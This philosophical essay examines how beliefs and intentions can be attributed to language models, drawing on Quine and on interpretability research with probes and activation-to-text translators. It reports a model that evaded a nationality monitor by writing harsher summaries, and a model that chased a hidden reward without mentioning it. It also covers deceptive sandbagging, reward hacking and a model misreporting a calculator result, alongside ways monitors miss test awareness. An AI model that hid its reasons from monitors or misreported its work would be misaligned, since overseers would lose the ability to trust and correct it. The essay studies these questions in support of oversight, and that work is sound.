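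The calculations inside SmartCredit, a bank's credit-scoring network, don't show that its numbers are about credit, because the same network, trained on other data, could have produced numbers about people's political views or favourite films. The numbers are about credit because SmartCredit's developers trained it on millions of old cases in which human assessors had given people credit scores. Cappelen and Dever defend a form of externalism, the view that what words or thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside the speaker, such as the history of a word. They argue that existing versions of externalism are too closely tied to human beings, and adapt them to machines.

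Externalism also explains why Mrs T could still refer to President McKinley, who died in 1901. The name "McKinley" referred to him because of how she had learned it and how other people used it. So her words could be about his assassination even if she no longer believed that it had happened.

Cappelen and Dever's approach can reduce content indeterminacy, because SmartCredit's training history supports interpreting its output as being about creditworthiness rather than something else. The approach does much less to reduce attitude indeterminacy. SmartCredit's output can mean that Lucie is a bad risk even if SmartCredit believes nothing, and Cappelen and Dever say that such systems arguably lack beliefs and desires. Likewise, a language model's sentence can be about McKinley whether the model believes it, is playing a character or has only learned to repeat it.

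### From believing to deceiving

Quine was willing to excuse a mental term for being remote from observation if it helped enough in explanation. Explanatory usefulness supports attributing beliefs to language models better than their similarity to humans does, because a belief can explain behavior even if the believer lacks a human body or human feelings. Smith and colleagues give an everyday example. A programmer notices that Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using one piece of software when he is using another, so he decides to mention this in the prompt and try again. By attributing this belief to Gemini, he can work out what has gone wrong and what to do about it.

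But explanations can't make up for a complete lack of outward signs, because someone has to check whether their predictions come true. Checking becomes harder as the attributions become more complex. For example, to deceive someone is to intend to cause a false belief in her. This definition adds no new readings, but any indeterminacy in "intending" and "believing" carries over to "deceiving". An interpreter must also know what the deceiver believes and what it is trying to make someone else believe.

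There is some evidence that models' reports of their intentions can depend on their earlier internal states and not just on the visible conversation. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's answer to an unrelated question, and in the next turn Claude said that the word had been an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into Claude's activations before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. However, Lindsey injected a representation of bread, not a plan to say "bread". Claude may have been using a rough rule that a word is intended if its concept was already active.

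Smith and colleagues want to know when a model is engaged in strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that nobody can label examples of it without first making claims about the model's beliefs and goals. Inferring a belief from an action requires some idea of the goal. We can usually assume safely that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, but a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain.

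They adapt a scale of deception from research on animals:

| Level | Example in nature or human life | Example in machines |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator makes pictures that another network can't tell from real ones |
| Conditioned | An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened | A model gives wrong answers to users called Alice |
| Complex | A poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold | A model does badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it released |

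Complex deception, unlike conditioned deception, depends on what the deceiver thinks the other party will believe. The two can be hard to tell apart. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical, because a dog that just keeps whining has probably learned a habit.

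Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely after such narrow training.

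A model may give a wrong answer on purpose without trying to make the user believe it. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter. It may well have had the right answer and chosen the wrong one on purpose, but it often went on to tell the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan. That makes it hard to attribute to Gemma an intention to make the user believe the wrong answer, although a more capable model trying to disrupt the plan might have kept quiet about it.

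A model's written reasoning can support an attribution of belief or intention. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user and then does so, the attribution is usually clear. But models don't always write down what determines their answers, and Smith and colleagues expect that future models may deceive without writing anything about it.

The best reply to Smith and colleagues' worries is that researchers can run far more tests on a model than on a dog. They can change what the model has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model had a given belief or goal. Smith and colleagues also recommend such counterfactual tests. If the loan model was hiding its reasons from the monitor, it should become more open once it has good evidence that the monitor is gone, whereas if it just had a habit of harsh description, that habit should continue.

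A model that is told nobody is monitoring it might change its beliefs, but it might also start role-playing or suspect a test, which is not a problem in tests on dogs. Researchers can reduce this problem by presenting the same information in several ways, for instance in a log file that the model finds while working. If the model's behaviour changes in the same way each time, role-play becomes a less plausible explanation.

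Smith and colleagues accept that some questions would remain open even then. A man who arrives at his office without his keycard says he left it at home. They doubt there is always a fact about whether he believes he left it on the bed, in the bedroom, or in a coat pocket, and they mention Quine's indeterminacy of translation. Such gaps are mostly harmless, because he will go home and look for the keycard in any case. Whether the loan model had a plan or a habit matters much more, because a model with a plan may find another way to hide its reasons when someone improves the monitor.

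## Looking for beliefs inside the network

Nobody can tell from the loan model's summaries whether it planned to hide its reasons or had only picked up a habit of harsh description. A researcher who could find a plan in the model's activations would not have to infer one from the summaries. By Quine's test, there is such a plan to find only if a reasonably short physiological description, without mental terms, would pick it out.

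The ban on mental terms keeps the test from being trivial. A dualist, who believes that minds are distinct from bodies, can describe the bodily state that goes with anxiety as the state a body is in when its mind is anxious. That description is short and always available, but it is no use to a physicalist, because it helps only those who already know which minds are anxious.

The demand for a short description rules out Quine's enormous list of people who believe Homer was blind. Someone compiling the list must already know who holds the belief, and the list doesn't help them decide whether the next person does. A short description has to rely on something the cases have in common.

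The test applies to a neural network with little change. A network's belief that p is genuine if a reasonably short rule about its activations, stated without mental terms, identifies when it believes that p. Quine could only imagine a full description of a nervous system, but researchers with access to a network can record every number it computes.

Researchers can also measure how long a rule is. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the truth of a sentence, from these activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a layer has 8,192 numbers per token, a linear probe for it takes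 8,193 numbers to write down, one weight for each plus the threshold. A list of a million recorded activations would take more than eight billion numbers.

Short rules may be fairly common. According to thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. This gives some hope that a network's states can be described briefly. But a neuron that responds to a topic, such as Greek poets, doesn't record a claim about it, such as whether any of them was blind.

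Complete access to the activations helps with only half of the test. The rule must also pick out the right occasions, and checking this requires knowing when the network believes that p. Quine admitted that he could not find an intelligible way to distinguish the periods when someone believes that the poet was blind from other periods.

### Belief as whatever is consistent

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without that knowledge. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a state that behaves as belief should towards a statement and its negation. Nobody tells the computer which statements are true. It works in four steps:

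1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and make two texts from it, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations, x⁺ for the "Yes" text and x⁻ for the "No" text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every x⁺ and the average "No" activation from every x⁻. Otherwise a probe could succeed just by detecting which word came last.
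4. Train a probe p, which turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second part is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

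Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions. On average, it was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers. The method's answers also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt led a model to give wrong ones.

This is Lewis's way of defining mental terms, but with only two relations, and "believing" names whatever state satisfies them. Lewis kept some old words, such as "perceiving" and "doing", which connected his theory to things people can observe. The loss has no such connection, so even a perfect probe doesn't show which answers are true. Swapping the probe's two numbers for every question reverses every answer but leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each probe under whichever labelling made it more accurate, which still requires the true answers.

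Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that the problem goes much further, because a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any division of the questions into two groups. For instance, it could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two numbers in every pair would add up to one and one of them would be zero, so the loss would be zero. The probe's output would show only whether a question has an even number of letters, yet by the standard of the loss nothing could be a better candidate for belief.

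They also proved that any probe has rivals with exactly the same loss. Both parts of the formula treat the two texts alike, so swapping the two numbers for a single question reverses the answer to that question without changing the loss. With twenty questions, there are 2²⁰ patterns of answers, more than a million, all with the same loss. The result is close to Newman's objection to Russell, except that here a computer might actually produce one of the unwanted readings.

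The proof allows any probe, while Burns and colleagues used linear ones. But when an activation has several thousand numbers and there are only a few hundred questions, some linear probe will fit almost any pattern of answers. Most of these patterns would not carry over to new questions, so the method can succeed only if truth is the most prominent of the features that do carry over.

Probes meant to find a network's beliefs often find something else. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and added a random word, "banana" or "shed", to each prompt. Many of the probes learned to tell banana prompts from shed prompts instead of positive reviews from negative ones. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice about the review, and the probes tended to find Alice's opinion.

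The banana example shows that a method can find a prominent feature instead of knowledge, though better prompts might fix this. Alice's opinions are a harder problem because they are as consistent across a statement and its negation as anyone's. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods without labels to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

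### Probes with labels

Researchers have moved on from both papers and now mostly train probes on labelled examples. A person decides which training statements are true, so these probes rely on outside information that contrast-consistent search did without. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that early probes trained on plain statements often failed on the same statements with "not" added. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained much of this in *Truth is Universal*. Models have one direction in their activations that separates true from false statements generally, and another that reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on plain statements mixes the two.

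By 2025 probes of this kind worked well on particular tasks. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. They set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations, and it caught 95 to 99 percent of the responses they had labelled deceptive. They still thought this was not good enough for a robust defence. The labels are also open to dispute because, as Smith and colleagues argue, calling a response deceptive already assumes something about the model's beliefs and goals.

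In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) questioned the two relations. They tested 16 open models with statements that were true, false or neither, and found an internal signal for "neither" that was distinct from the signals for truth and falsehood. For example, a model may have no view about a statement involving a made-up place, but a method that requires confidence would still assign it one. They also found that the signals for truth and falsehood are not always symmetrical, and that a linear probe may miss the signal in some models.

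In 2026 developers use probes to detect specific states. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a linear probe that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos to detect whether the model recognised that it was being tested, which it apparently did between 8 and 17 percent of the time. The essay cautions that a probe may be biased towards the contexts its makers thought of, and that a model may have several directions for what people regard as one concept. It also warns that if developers penalise a model during training whenever the probe responds, training may move the concept somewhere else.

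That last point is a difficulty for Quine's test as well as for engineers. Suppose further training changes the direction that encodes the state a probe was reading, but the model behaves exactly as before. The short rule no longer picks out the state, although nobody would think the model had stopped believing anything. Even if a rule written for one network at one time is short enough to pass the test, we may learn little from it about what belief is in networks generally.

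Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anyone can check whether an agent solved the problem or tampered with the tests, so a probe for this kind of cheating is easier to validate than a probe for belief. The word "know" in the title is a stronger claim. The signal might indicate that the model recognises it is cheating, or only that it is doing something unusual with test files. Distinguishing the two would require testing cases where each occurs without the other.

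### Four requirements and a thought log

Consistency may not be enough for a representation to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four requirements. The representation should be accurate on subjects where the model can be expected to do well, and coherent across logically related statements. It should be uniform, so that the model represents truth in the same way in geography as in chemistry. The model should also use the representation, so that altering it changes what the model does.

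Accuracy comes closest to being a criterion in the sense defined at the start. Researchers can look up whether Canberra is the capital of Australia without knowing anything about a model's mind. If the model answers geography questions well, a representation that marks this claim as false is a poor candidate for its beliefs. This requirement would have ruled out banana and shed. But it fails in the cases where people most want an answer. It cannot identify a false belief, and it cannot help with whether Homer was blind, since nobody knows. On most subjects, a representation of what an encyclopaedia would print would also pass, whether or not the model agreed with the encyclopaedia.

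Testing whether the model uses a representation also gives researchers something to observe, because they can change the activations and read what the model writes next. But they have to decide which changes in behaviour fit the belief, and that requires an assumption about the model's goals. A model that takes the answer to be B will write "B" if it is trying to help and may write "A" if it is trying to mislead. Similarly, the woman's umbrella was evidence of her belief about rain only to someone who knew how much she minded getting wet. The test also still doesn't separate the model's own beliefs from its representation of Alice's opinion, since the model uses that representation too when it continues a conversation in which she speaks.

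Requiring coherence only adds more relations to the two in contrast-consistent search, covering "and", "or" and "if" as well as "not". This stricter test will exclude many accidental features, but not one that tracks the opinions of a well-drawn character, since those may be more coherent than the model's own.

Uniformity limits what kind of state can count as a belief, rather than serving as a criterion or a relation between mental terms. It plays the role that concision played for Quine and naturalness played for Lewis. A state that is one direction for rivers, another for kings and a third for chemical elements would still be a list, only a shorter one. Herrmann and Levinstein treat their requirements as matters of degree, which seems right, but like Quine they leave open how much variation across subjects is too much.

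The requirements work better together than any one of them does alone. Accuracy connects the representation to the world and use connects it to behaviour, much as "perceiving" and "doing" anchored the two ends of the toy theory. Beliefs about capitals and chemical elements are well connected to both the world and behaviour.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Australian philosopher David Chalmers proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or assigning a probability to the proposition that it is hot outside. His central challenge is "thought logging", which means building a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time, rather than testing for a single representation. He is willing to use these terms in a broad sense that does not require consciousness or everything else that human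 belief may involve.

Chalmers examines existing methods against this goal and finds that none achieves it. A probe can detect only what researchers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few patterns from a large learned list, don't require researchers to choose a target in advance, but they mostly identify concepts rather than whole propositions. They may show that the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is active in a model's processing without showing whether the model believes the bridge is open, wants it to be open, or is writing a story in which it collapses. A model's written reasoning contains whole propositions, but it may leave out what determined the answer.

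A thought log would need to identify both the proposition and the attitude correctly. For the proposition, Chalmers looks to theories of what gives mental states their content, which appeal to the information a state carries about the world and to how the system uses it. These criteria are of the same sort as accuracy and use. There is less guidance for identifying the attitude, because a belief differs from a desire or a supposition mainly in its relations to other states, so this part of the log would rest largely on those relations. Chalmers sets out clearly what a successful tool would have to deliver, but a log entry such as "believes that the tests passed" would need checking like any other attribution.

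### Any algorithm in any network

The demand for use suggests a more ambitious approach. Instead of looking for one belief, researchers can write down a whole algorithm, with steps for what the system takes in, concludes and does, and ask whether the network carries it out. The usual test works like this:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the variable might be which name appears twice.
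2. Find a map that matches this variable with some part of the network's activations.
3. Run the network on two different sentences and replace the matched part in one run with its value from the other.
4. Check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

This test depends on real causes and effects inside the network, but it becomes uninformative if any map is allowed, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can map any network onto any algorithm. They then trained very flexible maps on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not complete the sentence about Mary and John. The maps reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy.

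Even an untrained network usually produces different activations for different sentences, so a flexible enough map can identify the sentence from its activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and write back activations that produce the right output. The map solves the problem, using the network only to store information. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton if the rock's states are matched with the automaton's in a suitable way. Sutter and colleagues found something similar in an experiment, with a perfect score.

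The obvious reply is that maps should be simple. Most researchers already use linear maps, which can rotate and select activations but can't work out grammar by themselves, so they have much less scope to solve the task in place of the network. This is Quine's reply to the long list, and it is a good one, because any mapping can be made to fit by adding enough to it. The length of the mapping therefore has to count against the claim.

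Sutter and colleagues answer that the definition of the test doesn't require linear maps. Researchers add the requirement because they assume that networks store information linearly. If a network stores information nonlinearly, a linear map will miss it, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's results suggest that this happens with information about truth in some models. Researchers who allow slightly more complex maps then have to set a limit on complexity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose one.

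In practice, the choice between maps need not be arbitrary. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest approaching such questions through generalisation and prediction. A map fitted on sentences about shops and drinks should also predict what happens with letters and parcels, or in another language. Researchers can compare a simple map with a complicated one on cases that were not used to fit either, and so judge them by what they predict rather than how they look. This also gives a reason for preferring short maps, one that Quine only hinted at. But prediction could not decide between maps that did equally well on every new case.

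### Translating activations into text

The latest tools no longer use simple maps. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one language model to describe in English what another is computing, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so they can't check the descriptions against known answers. Instead, a second copy of the model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and a description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

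The system has a verbaliser, which turns an activation h into a text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Both begin as copies of the model under study. Training has two stages:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and writes short summaries of what a language model "must be thinking about" at the point where each snippet ends. The researchers train the verbaliser to produce such a summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.
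2. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions of new activations. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the squared distance between h and ĥ is small, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions.

The researchers measure success by how much of the variance in the activations the reconstructions explain. A system that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage typically scores 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

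This measure doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs produced garbled text while their scores went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the finished systems had developed a private code. They reordered the points in each description, paraphrased it or translated it into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. So the reconstructor seems to rely on what the descriptions mean.

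Researchers could check some of the verbaliser's claims against the text the model had been reading, and a substantial share were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred over several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

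Claims about what the model is thinking can't be checked against a text, so the researchers tested whether they could use an edited description of the model's activations to change its output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally ended the second with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and changed the rhymes and food to match. They had the reconstructor produce activations from both versions, then added the difference to the model's own activations. At sufficient strength, this eliminated "rabbit" from the completions and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, but the intervention worked cleanly only about half the time.

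In a second experiment, which bears more directly on belief, a user asked Claude for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Editing the description at a single token, so that it described a penalty for even numbers instead, made odd answers much more likely. Here the edited word could not appear in the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the situation, and that the choice of number depended on that belief. The behaviour was fragile, though, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

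The researchers most want to know whether Claude thinks it is being tested, but they acknowledge that a model's true belief is unobservable. They therefore changed conditions that ought to affect that belief and checked whether the descriptions of the model's internals changed too. Mentions of testing exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The mentions became more frequent when the researchers added a pattern associated with being tested, and less frequent when they subtracted it. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests never increased them. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of counterfactual testing for behaviour, and the researchers apply it to descriptions of internals. The method supports comparisons between conditions, but a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean that Claude is 20 percent sure it is being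 tested, or that it suspects a test a fifth of the time.

The descriptions would not pass Quine's own test, which requires a reasonably short description in non-mental terms. Each is under 500 tokens, but they are full of mental words like "suspects" and "plans", much like the dualist's description of a bodily state as the one that goes with anxiety. The non-mental description of the same state consists of the activation itself and two entire language models, which is not reasonably short. The worry about flexible maps also applies to the translators, because a verbaliser with billions of parameters may infer things that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other means.

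Sometimes that works very well. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the data.

Developers have a practical reason to accept tools that fall short of Quine's standard. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from fully explaining networks to work that can help with safety soon. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems, and investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey reports that translating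 activations into text is proving tractable, and that such tools now form the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and they are expensive to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and agents' transcripts are often longer.

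### Could two translators disagree?

A translator in a production monitor is in much the same position as Quine's linguist, except that it translates activations instead of the speech of an unknown people. Could two translators reconstruct activations equally well and still give conflicting translations, as two linguists' manuals could?

Two translators with the same score can differ in what they leave out. Suppose that the subject of a conversation accounts for 40 percent of the variance in some activations, a suspicion of being tested for 30 percent, and the user's nationality for 30 percent. A translator that reports the subject and the suspicion scores 0.7, and so does one that reports the subject and the nationality. Neither is wrong, but a monitor built on the second would miss the suspicion.

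Tools that read the same network can give different results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compare three versions of a method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, and find that the newest more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. Astral Codex Ten notes that in 2024 and 2025 different teams mapped the features of the same AI and reported different results. Results can also depend on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. The output of a translator for a layer near the middle mentioned this motive, while the output of one for a later layer mentioned only particular biases. But the two translators were reading different activations, so both may have been right.

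Descriptions that really conflict are easy to construct in theory. If the verbaliser swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same, just as Davidson's scheme for "Rome" leaves the truth value of every sentence unchanged. But the poem can be used to detect the swap. If a researcher edited the swapped description from "mouse" to "rabbit", the couplet would then end in "mouse". The model's output is in ordinary English, which the swap doesn't affect, so it serves as a criterion for what the descriptions are about.

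In practice the first stage of training also keeps translators from drifting into such codes, but it makes agreement between them less impressive. Two translators that began as copies of the same model and learned from the same summaries would probably describe an activation in similar terms, including similar mental terms, much as two linguists from the same school might produce similar manuals. The mental terms came from the summaries, which were written by a model that the researchers had asked to imagine what a language model was thinking. To learn more from comparing translators, researchers would have to vary the summaries, for example by writing half of them without mental vocabulary, and see which claims still appear.

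Conflicts between translators over the attitude would be harder to detect than conflicts over rabbits. One translator might report that Claude suspects it is in a test, and another that Claude is reading something typical of tests. If the two conditions nearly always occur together, a reconstructor can learn to rebuild the activation from either sentence. Something like this confusion occurred when the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts for awareness of being tested. Both were conversations about how to design evaluations, with no sign that Claude thought it was being tested. Cases like these, where the subject is testing but Claude has no reason to suspect a test, could distinguish the two translators.

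In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 as if the calculator had agreed. The descriptions contained references to deception that could have triggered a monitor's alarm. But these references appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, and the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. Their conclusion depends on the observable position of the words and on an old relation between mental terms, that people who plan to deceive usually have the plan before they speak.
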